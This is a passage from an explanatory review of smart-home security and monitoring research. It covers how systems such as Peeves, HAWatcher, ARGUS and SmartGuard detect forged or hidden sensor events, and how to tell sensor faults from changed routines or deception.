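2. For each sensor, the software finds the interval in which the event shows most clearly. When the door closes, the light changes mainly before the contact reports, and the vibration comes in the four seconds afterwards.
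3. It subtracts the sensor's average over the preceding interval, which removes slow changes such as the weather. It then computes the minimum, maximum, mean, sum and standard deviation.
4. It keeps the features that reveal most about whether the event happened. Together they form the event's fingerprint.
5. A support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, learns to separate events from non-events.
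6. In use, the software measures which side of the boundary the new readings fall on and how far from it they are. It rejects the reported event if this score falls below a threshold.

Step 4 uses relative mutual information:

RMI = [H(event) − H(event | feature)] / H(event)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about whether the event happened. If that uncertainty is 1 bit at first and 0.2 bits once the vibration is known, the vibration feature scores 80%. Peeves keeps features that score above 40%. For the closing door, the best sound feature scored 100%, and the best vibration and light features each scored 99%. Sound sensors worked anywhere in the room, but an accelerometer at the far end hardly registered the door.

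The researchers used the first day to choose intervals and features, then trained on the first half of the remaining data and tested on the second. The table shows eight of the 22 events. A false alarm here is a real event that Peeves rejected.

| Event | Real events in the test | Forgeries caught with no false alarms | False alarms when Peeves catches 99.9% of forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door opened | 179 | 100% | 0 |
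| Door closed | 177 | 100% | 0 |
| Fridge opened | 28 | 100% | 0 |
| Light on | 25 | 99.98% | 0 |
| Window opened | 24 | 0.35% | 1 |
| Window closed | 24 | 17.63% | 8 |
| Doorbell used | 27 | 0.36% | 15 |
| Radiator off | 21 | 7.65% | 21 |

Peeves separated real from forged events perfectly for nine of the 22 event types. The abstract reports a detection rate above 99.9% with no false alarms for 15 types, but the paper's results show rates of 99.6% to 99.8% for three of these when no false alarms are allowed. A single odd event can have a large effect, as when one window opening looked so unlike the others that accepting it as real meant accepting nearly every forgery. The researchers suggest that somebody may have opened the window only an inch.

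Some of the perfect scores are based on few events. With no false alarms in 28 fridge openings, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. For the 179 door openings, the upper limit is 1.7%. At that rate, a door that opens 20 times a day would cause a false alarm about every three days. The office door also had an automatic closer, which probably made its closings unusually alike. A door that a resident closes gently may leave weaker traces.

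### Attackers who wait or hide events

In the results above, the attacker forges an event at a random moment. Birnbach and colleagues also tested an attacker who could read every sensor live and wait until the readings resembled those of the desired event. This attacker used a copy of the verifier but had only the readings from before the forgery.

In this test, the researchers set the verifier to catch 99% of randomly timed forgeries. When the attacker was most selective about timing, the median wait to forge a fridge closing was about eight minutes, and 56% of attempts succeeded. For a door closing, the median wait was 29 minutes and 27% of attempts succeeded. For a door opening, the wait was 26 minutes and 2% succeeded. Door closings are easier to time than openings because some of their traces appear before the contact sensor reports the event.

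Eight minutes is not long for a program that can run unattended, although the researchers call the waits lengthy. However, the 99% setting favours the attacker. At their best thresholds, all three fingerprints caught every forgery in the test data, so an attacker would have had no moment to exploit.

*Haunted house* (2022), a follow-up by the same three researchers, extends Peeves to look for real events that an attacker has hidden. For 11 of the 22 event types, the new version detected most hidden events without any false alarms.

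The follow-up also drops the assumption that the sensors used for checking can be trusted. An attacker who could alter the sensors' live data could defeat a verifier with a single classifier, so the researchers introduced a more secure version based on sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several sensors. In a classifier that adds up weighted features, for example, one extreme false reading can outweigh all the true ones. If five sensors each had one vote instead, the attacker would have to falsify three of them.

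### Rules that link devices

A home with fewer than 48 sensors can still check its devices against one another. *Effective Security Schemes for Smart Home Internet of Things* (Fu, 2022) describes HAWatcher, an anomaly detector that learns relations between devices. It derives candidate relations from the home's automation rules and device types, keeps those that hold in the event log, and raises an alarm when new events violate one.

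Suppose a lamp normally raises the reading of a nearby light sensor. If the hub receives "lamp ON" but the sensor's reading does not rise, the report is suspect. Checks based on automation rules give weaker protection. If the hub turns on the hall lamp whenever the hall detector reports motion, a motion event without a lamp event suggests a fault or a blocked command. But a forged motion event would pass the check, because the hub would respond by turning on the lamp.

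HAWatcher was more than 97% accurate in tests in four real homes or similar settings. Ozmen and colleagues cite a precision of 98% and a recall of 94%, so about two in 100 alarms were false and six in 100 anomalies were missed. When they rebuilt HAWatcher and tested it on 12 inserted and 12 deleted events, it caught all 24 without a false alarm. Changes to the automation rules may also cause false alarms, and Fu measured this effect separately.

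### Events that imitate or hide one another

HAWatcher and Peeves both learn the traces of each event separately, but several things can happen in a home at once. Ozmen and his co-authors found three ways to exploit this:

- **Cover:** A television produces light and sound. While it is on, an attacker can forge "lamp ON", because the light sensor already shows a high reading.
- **Cancellation:** An oven warms a room and an air conditioner cools it. If both are running, the temperature may hardly change, so an attacker can delete the report that the oven is on.
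- **Substitution:** A computer monitor and a lamp may affect only the same light sensor. When somebody turns on the monitor, an attacker can delete that report and forge "lamp ON" in its place.

The researchers tested both systems in a studio flat with seven actuators and nine sensors, and in a room set up for a patient with five actuators and seven sensors. An actuator is a device that changes something in the home, such as a lock or a heater. Of the 24 fingerprints the two systems learned, 17 (71%) were vulnerable to at least one of these attacks.

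The first remedy, software patching, adds fingerprints for combinations of events. For sound, the combined level comes from adding the energies of the sources. Suppose a fan and an alarm each produce 55 decibels at a sensor. Together they produce

10 × log₁₀(10^5.5 + 10^5.5) ≈ 58 decibels

If the fan is running and the hub receives "alarm ON", the patched software checks for a sound level of 58 decibels. A reading of 55 shows that the message was forged, though background noise could hide this 3-decibel difference. Software patching can't help when a sensor reports only whether there is sound, or when two events leave the same traces.

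The second remedy is to move sensors. In the studio flat, the door lock and the toaster set off the same sound sensor, which could report only "sound" or "no sound". The researchers used models of each device's effects to find a place where the sensor would detect the lock but not the toaster, and moved a second sensor to detect the toaster. The first sensor's direction from the lock mattered as well as its distance, since at the same distance but the wrong angle it still detected the toaster.

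| | HAWatcher | Peeves |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable fingerprints | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Successful attacks before repair | 11 | 10 |
| Attacks stopped by software patching | 7 (64%) | 4 (40%) |
| Attacks stopped by moving sensors | 4 | 6 |
| Sensors moved | 2 | 4 |

The two remedies together stopped every attack in the test, but the researchers had performed the events themselves over three days in each home and assumed that the attacker couldn't alter the sensors. The protection also depends on the layout, so the weakness may return if someone moves the toaster closer to the lock. A sensor placed to pick up only one device is also less useful for checking others.

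### Unusual commands and sequences

Some anomaly detectors test whether an event fits the usual pattern of activity, without checking its physical traces. *ARGUS* (Rieger, Chilese and colleagues, 2023) models the states and actions of all the devices in a home. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. The network is trained only on normal behaviour, so it reproduces unusual behaviour poorly, and a large error raises an alarm.

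ARGUS looks for harmful commands that would be normal in another context. TU Darmstadt's announcement, *ARGUS Paper on Detecting Stealthy Infiltration Attacks against Smart-Homes Accepted at USENIX*, gives the examples of turning off the heating while the owner is on a winter holiday, opening a smart lock to break in, and spying through a camera. In tests on several real homes, ARGUS had an F1 score of at least 99.64% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.03%. At that rate, a detector making 1,000 checks a day would raise a false alarm about every three days.

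*Make Your Home Safe* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SmartGuard, which also measures how well a network can reproduce a sequence of actions. It takes into account the hour, the day of the week and how long each device stays in one state. During training, it hides the actions that the network reproduces least accurately, so the network has to learn rare habits. When it scores new data, it gives less weight to actions that were erratic in training, such as suddenly putting on music.

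The researchers inserted ten kinds of artificial anomaly into three datasets, each covering about a month. They also retested ARGUS on the same data. The table gives the range of recall across the datasets.

| Anomaly | Example | ARGUS | SmartGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device used too often | Lights flicker on and off | 98.0–98.6% | 98.6–99.9% |
| Actions that don't belong together | Window opens while the smart lock is locked | 56.7–98.8% | 97.5–99.8% |
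| Wrong time | Water valve opens at midnight | 53.0–66.8% | 92.0–99.9% |
| Wrong duration | Shower runs for too long | 51.2–73.3% | 99.6–99.8% |

ARGUS's weaker results on timing show how much a detector's score depends on the attacks in the test. The same caution applies to SmartGuard's scores, because its developers chose test anomalies that match what it models. When they removed the time information, its F1 score for detecting wrong times and durations on one dataset fell from above 99% to about 68%.

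The researchers set SmartGuard's threshold so that 5% of the normal sequences in their validation data scored above it and would trigger false alarms. Their smallest dataset has 1,765 sequences from about a month, or about 55 a day. If later behaviour resembled the validation data, SmartGuard would raise nearly three false alarms a day.

A forged event that fits the routine may not raise an alarm, as with SHATTER's false schedules. A forged breakfast at the usual hour could also go undetected, although a vibration sensor on the fridge could show that its door never moved.

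### Forged stretches of a continuous signal

An attacker can also splice one person's data into another's recording. Xin, Phoha and Salekin (2022) studied this with phones and wearable sensors in *Combating False Data Injection Attacks on Human-Centric Sensing Applications*. In one simulation, they replaced parts of a walking signal with other people's jogging data. Once at least 60% of the signal was forged, an activity recogniser labelled more than half of the samples as jogging.

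The Siamese-MIL detector checks whether a sample contains data from more than one person. It cuts ten seconds of movement data into nine overlapping segments and compares all 36 possible pairs. A neural network scores how likely each pair is to come from the same person. The detector accepts the sample if every pair scores above 0.5 and otherwise reports a forgery. The researchers only had to label whole samples as genuine or forged, not each segment.

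The many comparisons make up for a weak network. If two of the nine segments are forged, 14 pairs mix genuine and forged data. In one dataset, the network recognised only 46.34% of mixed pairs. If its errors were independent, the chance of missing all 14 would be

(1 − 0.4634)^14 ≈ 0.0002

The same assumption predicts too many false alarms. The network accepted 98.95% of genuine pairs, so a genuine sample would pass all 36 comparisons only 0.9895^36, or 68%, of the time. The detector's average F1 of 92.66% across three datasets suggests that it does better. Errors on overlapping segments are probably correlated, which makes false alarms less common and missed forgeries more common than the assumption predicts.

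Xin and colleagues found forgeries harder to detect when they made up 10% or 90% of a sample, because fewer pairs then include both sources. When the researchers combined walking with climbing stairs, detection at these extremes fell to between 70% and 75%. The method is of little use for a fridge contact sensor, because its events contain no information about the person who caused them.

### The limits of adversarial training

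Adversarial training prepares the recogniser itself for forged data. During training, the software searches for the small change δ that causes the largest error, then adjusts the recogniser to give the correct label anyway:

minimise the average of max J(f(x + δ), l), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

As in the earlier attacks, J is the error of recogniser f when the correct label is l, and ε limits the size of the change. Retraining therefore protects only against the kinds and sizes of change it included. When Chathoth and Lee designed a new attack against their retrained recogniser, most attempts succeeded. Retraining on staged behaviour is similarly weak against new tricks.

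For an event log, the limit would be the number of edits an attacker can make. Suppose an attacker can add an event from any of 14 sensors in any of the 18 minutes around breakfast. There are 252 ways to add one event, but more than 2.6 million ways to add three. The training software can't try every combination for every example, so it has to search for the most damaging ones and may miss some.

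Some attacks remain possible however well the search works. In the first Kasteren home, only the front door contact records a departure, so a single forged door event produces the same log as a real departure. A recogniser trained to ignore the forged event would also ignore the real one. Only evidence from outside the log, such as vibration in the door frame, can distinguish the two.

### Which defence stops which deception

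| Threat | Message authentication | Physical check | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody without the key inserts an event | Blocks it | Can expose it if the event should leave traces | Can expose it if it is unusual |
| A hacked contact reports a false event | No protection | Can expose it if the event should leave traces | Can expose it if it is unusual |
| A hacked contact hides a real event | No protection | Can expose it if the traces are distinctive | Can expose it if the gap is unusual |
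| An attacker controls the hub | No protection | No protection if the hub does the checking | No protection if the hub does the checking |
| A deceiver really opens the door | No protection | Confirms the event | Can expose it if it is unusual |

Physical checks are the most direct defence against a forged door event, but they can't expose a staged activity made up of real events. If a resident opens the fridge at seven and takes nothing out, the light, air pressure and vibration all change as expected, so even a perfect verifier would confirm that the door opened.

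## Telling a broken sensor from deception and from a changed routine

Event verification usually starts with a reported event, so a silent sensor provides nothing to verify. The silence can have several causes, as with the contact sensor on Aruba's kitchen back door.

### Three causes for one silence

Suppose the contact sensor on a grocery cupboard normally fires several times a day and then sends nothing for a week. The sensor may have failed. The resident may have changed her routine, perhaps because a relative now brings cooked meals. Or someone may be hiding that the cupboard is being used, for example by taping a magnet to the switch so that it always reads CLOSED.

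| Cause | Assumed chance in any week | Probability after a silent week |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | 1.9% | 27% |
| Changed routine | 5% | 71% |
| Deception | 0.1% | 1% |

The weekly failure rate is 1 − exp(−1/52), or about 1.9%, based on the one-year mean sensor life used earlier. The other two rates are guesses. If each cause makes silence certain and only one is present at a time, the probability that a particular cause explains the silence is its rate divided by the sum of all three. For failure, this is 1.9/7.0, or 27%.

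The silence shows that something is wrong or different, but it doesn't help identify the cause, because all three causes are equally likely to produce it. A changed routine is still 2.6 times as likely as a failure, just as it was before the silent week. Their relative probabilities therefore depend entirely on the assumed rates. If somebody in the home has a strong motive to deceive, the rate of deception might be 1% a week, and the probability of deception after a silent week would be 13%.

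A second observation helps if its probability depends on the cause. Suppose the contact sensor should also have sent a battery report at the end of the week. The second column below is again an assumption. It allows for a few failures that leave the radio working, such as a magnet falling off the door, and assumes that deceivers remove the battery half the time.

| Cause | Chance of a missing report | Probability if the report is missing | Probability if the report arrives |
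|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | 90% | 92% | 4% |
| Changed routine | 2% | 5% | 95% |
| Deception | 50% | 3% | 1% |

The report distinguishes a failure from a changed routine well, but it is of little use for detecting deception, because removing a battery stops a sensor's messages just as a flat battery does. Mertens, Debard and colleagues (2021) used a faster version of this check in *Motion Sensor-Based Detection of Outlier Days Supporting Continuous Health Assessment*. Their motion sensors sent a "heartbeat" message after ten minutes without movement, so the system could tell an empty room from a dead sensor.

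Some faults also show up as an invalid order of events in the log. *DomusFM* (2026) notes that the events of an ideal binary sensor must alternate, so two OPEN events in a row usually indicate a problem with the sensor, the network or other equipment. *Sanity Checks in Smart Home Sensor Streams*, by Taleb, Villemaire and colleagues, presents a toolbox that checks for wrongly ordered events, among other errors. A change of routine can't make a door open twice without closing. But checking the order of events won't catch a sensor that stops sending them, or a forger who adds a matching CLOSED event.

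### Tolerating faults and resisting deception

A recogniser that tolerates missing sensors is easier to fool with a fake activity. The following derivation is an illustration, not a published result.

Suppose a real dinner triggers all n sensors that the recogniser associates with dinner, and the recogniser reports a dinner when at least k of them fire.

- If f sensors fail silently, n − f still fire. The recogniser accepts the dinner as long as n − f ≥ k, so it tolerates up to n − k failures.
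- Somebody who wants to fake a dinner must trigger k sensors.
- Somebody who wants to hide a real dinner must leave at most k − 1 sensors firing, and so must silence n − k + 1.

With six sensors, the results are as follows.

| | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failures tolerated | 4 | 2 |
| Sensors needed to fake a dinner | 2 | 4 |
| Sensors to silence to hide a dinner | 5 | 3 |

The first two rows always add up to n, so for every extra failure the recogniser tolerates, faking a dinner takes one fewer sensor. Hiding a dinner becomes harder, because the deceiver has to silence one more sensor. A low k therefore suits a home where somebody might conceal activity, and a high k suits one where a carer might fake meals. Idea's rule that the groceries cupboard alone indicates breakfast is equivalent to k = 1, which tolerates the most failures and is the easiest to fake.

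If each sensor is down 10% of the time, independently of the others, the recogniser misses about 1.6% of real dinners with k = 4 and less than 0.01% with k = 2. If one hub serves all six sensors, the recogniser misses every dinner while the hub is down, at either setting.

Existing failures also help a deceiver. With k = 4 and two dead sensors, a deceiver can hide a dinner by silencing just one more. The recogniser could lower k to 2 whenever two sensors appear to have failed, but then somebody could unplug two sensors and fake a dinner by triggering two of the others.

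The derivation leaves out a lot. Real dinners don't always trigger every sensor, and a recogniser can check timing and order. Some sensors are stronger evidence than others, and some are much harder to trigger falsely. Physical cross-checks can make faking harder without raising k. Adding a seventh sensor of the same kind lets the system either tolerate one more failed sensor or require an attacker to fake one more, but not both.

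### Attempts to separate faults from behaviour

Monekosso and Remagnino (2013), in *Data reconciliation in a smart home sensor network*, modeled how sensors normally vary together. They compared principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns shared by all the sensors, with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the strongest links between two groups of sensors. If the fridge and stove sensors usually fire together, a fridge event without a stove event doesn't fit the model.

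According to ElHady and Provost, the method was also meant to distinguish sensor faults from unusual activities. But the two case studies they describe only injected faults into one sensor in the first Kasteren home, and gave no measure of accuracy. They included no unusual activities, so they can't show whether the method distinguishes these from faults. For example, a cold breakfast produces a fridge event without a stove event, as a failed stove sensor can.

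Another approach measures how strongly pieces of evidence contradict each other. In the earlier example of evidence theory, Dempster's rule discarded the contradictory product of 0.48. The transferable belief model, a variant of the theory, keeps it as a measure of conflict.

In *Detection of Abnormal Sensor Behaviour using TBM*, Marhic, Delahoche and colleagues used the transferable belief model (TBM) to compare a sensor's reading with a prediction from its previous state. Their simulated sensor had three states and was never supposed to jump directly between the first and the third. When it did, the prediction gave the new state a belief of 0.08 and the observation gave it 0.50, so the conflict between the two rose sharply. The software looked for short, high peaks in this conflict. These were hard to pick out automatically in the first version, where the conflict averaged 0.44 over the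 whole recording. A second version, which could also assign belief to "either of these two states", reduced the conflict when nothing was wrong.

With one sensor, though, a peak doesn't show whether the sensor's behaviour or the person's has changed. Comparing several sensors can help. *Anomalies recognition in a context aware architecture based on TBM approach* (Ricquebourg, Delahoche and colleagues, 2008) combined conflict between data sources with a check against predictions. ElHady and Provost describe a 2012 system from Marhic's group that uses conflict between at least three different sensors covering the same activity to look for faults, then compares the detected behaviour with the person's usual behaviour.

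Suppose a pressure mat, a camera and an accelerometer can all detect sitting. If the camera and accelerometer detect it but the mat doesn't, the mat is probably faulty. If all three detect sitting at 3 am, when the resident is normally in bed, her behaviour has probably changed. The next table shows how the same reasoning applies to deception.

| Do the sensors agree? | Does the activity fit the routine? | Likely explanation | Deception that looks the same |
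|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Normal activity | A well-timed staged activity |
| Yes | No | Changed routine | A badly timed staged activity |
| No | Yes, ignoring the odd sensor | Sensor fault | Forged readings from one sensor |
| No | No | Unclear | Several kinds |

Marhic's group tested the 2012 system on people sitting, lying and standing, unplugging one sensor at a time. They reported that it could still detect abnormal behaviour. But few homes have three different sensors for every activity.

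In 2018, ElHady and Provost wrote that how to tell failed sensors from unusual behaviour was still an unsolved problem. Shared homes make this harder. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (2026) explains that when a system can't tell which resident caused an event, it also has difficulty distinguishing a real change in one person's behaviour from the effect of someone else's presence, or detecting an intruder with confidence.

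### What checks on flagged days and homecomings found

Mertens and colleagues checked their system's alerts against video, which provides some rare evidence of what causes unusual data. They monitored three older people who lived alone, one for 18 months and two for three months. The software recorded which room the person was in during each interval, typically a minute, and built a reference day from the most common location at each time over the preceding days. It flagged a day if the share of intervals that differed from the reference was unusually high for that person.

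A dead sensor and a changed routine can produce the same record with this method. When no sensor detects movement, the software keeps the resident's location as the last known room. If she walks from the living room into a bedroom with a dead detector and sleeps for eight hours, the record puts her in the living room all night. It would be the same if she had fallen asleep at the living-room table, as one participant did twice.

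The system flagged ten days:

- On two days, the participant had slept at the table.
- On one day, a participant fell and lay on the floor for several hours until a nurse found her.
- On the two days after that, the same participant spent much more time than usual in the bedroom or bathroom.
- One day followed an exceptionally long evening in the bathroom, and another included a long outing.
- One day was the result of a sensor error.
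- On two days, the video showed nothing unusual.

Seven of the ten alerts reflected real changes in behaviour, and only one came from a fault. Ten days from three people are too few to estimate general rates, and faults would probably cause a larger share of alerts in a home with poorly maintained sensors. The researchers also couldn't use the video to find days that the system should have flagged but didn't, so they relied on interviews.

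Dahmen, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Activity Learning as a Foundation for Security Monitoring in Smart Homes*, added three simulated homecomings to 762 real ones from a two-person CASAS flat: a normal return with groceries, a burglar searching the cupboards, and an entry through the back door. The software scored the first five minutes of each homecoming by how much it differed from the rest.

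It flagged both simulated threats and five real homecomings. In three of these homecomings, a resident had opened many closets while packing to move out, which looked much like the burglar's search. The other two may have been visits by the research team to maintain the equipment. If residents came home twice a day, five false alarms in 762 homecomings would be about one every 11 weeks.

Faults can also hide unusual behaviour. In a separate test with 20 artificial anomalies in each of three homes, the software detected an average of 100% of them in two homes and 85% in the third. Dahmen and colleagues partly blame a door sensor in the third home that repeatedly sent OPEN and CLOSE messages in quick succession, which made the anomalies stand out less.

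### When the system is unsure

A recogniser can withhold a label when its best guess isn't probable enough. If a wrong label does five times as much harm as a missing one, it should withhold any label with a probability below 80%. In the earlier examples, a dead fridge contact led to the wrong label "drinking" with a probability of 62%, and a dead chair mat reduced the probability of the correct label "breakfast" to 65%. With an 80% threshold, the recogniser would withhold both labels, which would prevent one error but also lose one correct answer.

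Withholding low-probability labels gives little protection against deception, because a well-staged breakfast produces the same high probability as a real one. Some faults also lead a classifier to assign high probability to a wrong label, as the stuck front door sensor did with the Ulster decision tree.

The k-of-n rule can also have a middle range in which the system asks for confirmation. With six sensors, it could accept a dinner when at least four fire, reject it when none or one fires, and ask when two or three fire. A deceiver would have to trigger four sensors to fake a dinner, or silence five to hide one, without prompting a question. Using two thresholds combines the stronger protection from each column of the earlier table. With each sensor down 10% of the time, only about 1.6% of real dinners would prompt a question, but so would a snack that triggered two or three of the sensors.

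The rest of the system must treat a withheld label as "unknown". A meal alert that treated it as "no meal" would raise a false alarm every time the resident ate dinner but the label was withheld. But if the alert ignored uncertain periods altogether, it could miss a resident who had stopped eating.

Each way of resolving the uncertainty can settle some questions but not others.

| Response | What it can establish | What can mislead it | Burden on the resident |
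|---|---|---|---|
| Request a status message | Whether the battery and radio work | A blocked or moved sensor | None |
| Ask the resident | Whether her routine has changed | Forgetting or lying | A short interruption |
| Open the cupboard as a test | Whether the contact works now | An intermittent fault or a hacked contact | About a minute |
| Send a carer | Whether the resident is well | A carer who is the deceiver | A visit |
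| Turn on a camera | Who is there and what they are doing | Poor light or a blocked view | A large loss of privacy |

An easy test is to open the cupboard and check whether the contact sensor reports it. If it does, the sensor has not failed permanently, and under the earlier assumptions a changed routine is 50 times as likely as deception. If it doesn't, somebody needs to inspect the sensor, which could also reveal a taped magnet.

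Asking the resident is not always reliable. Mertens and colleagues note that older people often forget to mention falls and changes in sleep, and the participant who slept at the table hadn't reported it. Their system therefore gives the carer a clue to start the conversation with, such as "more time in the living room than expected".

Dahmen and colleagues use cameras, their most intrusive response, only after the software detects an unusual homecoming. The resident can then watch the video and decide whether there is a threat.

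### Missed emergencies, false alarms and intrusion

Mertens and colleagues argue that a missed event is worse than a false alarm, because a short conversation can clear up a false alarm, while a missed fall or illness can get worse. They tuned their system with a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / [(1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP]

TP is the number of events detected, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. They set β to 5 in two homes, which makes one missed event count as much as 25 false alarms. This setting caused too many false alarms in the third home, so they reduced β to 2 there, which makes one missed event count as much as 4 false alarms.

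If these ratios represent real costs, they also determine when a visit is worthwhile. With a ratio of 25, the chance of a serious problem must be above 1/26, or about 4%, and with a ratio of 4 it must be above 20%.

Suppose that one in 20 changes in grocery cupboard use means the resident has stopped eating properly. After a silent week, the chance of this is 71%/20, or 3.6%, just below the lower threshold. If the battery report then arrives, it is evidence that the sensor works, so the chance rises to 4.8% and a visit becomes worthwhile. If the report is missing, the chance falls to 0.3%, and the home needs a repair instead.

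Dismissing a real change as a fault could also delay a diagnosis. *X-BCD* (2026), a system for monitoring people with mild cognitive impairment, found that changes in cooking and sleep were especially useful for telling two groups of participants apart.

The calculation treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but repeated alarms can change how people behave, as with the unplugged smart mattresses in the Chinese housing complex. Each unplugged device is another silent sensor that the system has to classify. Frequent questions and visits may also give residents more reason to fake a normal routine.

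In urgent cases, such as a possible fall, somebody should call or visit the resident before anyone works out whether a sensor has failed. The participant who fell lay on the floor for hours, and the software normally analysed each day's data only after the day had ended. It could run earlier, but fault detectors can take hours or days to identify a dead sensor.

The answers from these checks could also train the system. *X-BCD* proposes learning from whether clinicians confirm or dismiss each detected change, and Dahmen and colleagues plan to have residents teach the system which anomalies matter. This should reduce false alarms when the answers are honest. But if a resident who is hiding an illness dismisses every alert about missed meals, the system will learn to stop sending them.
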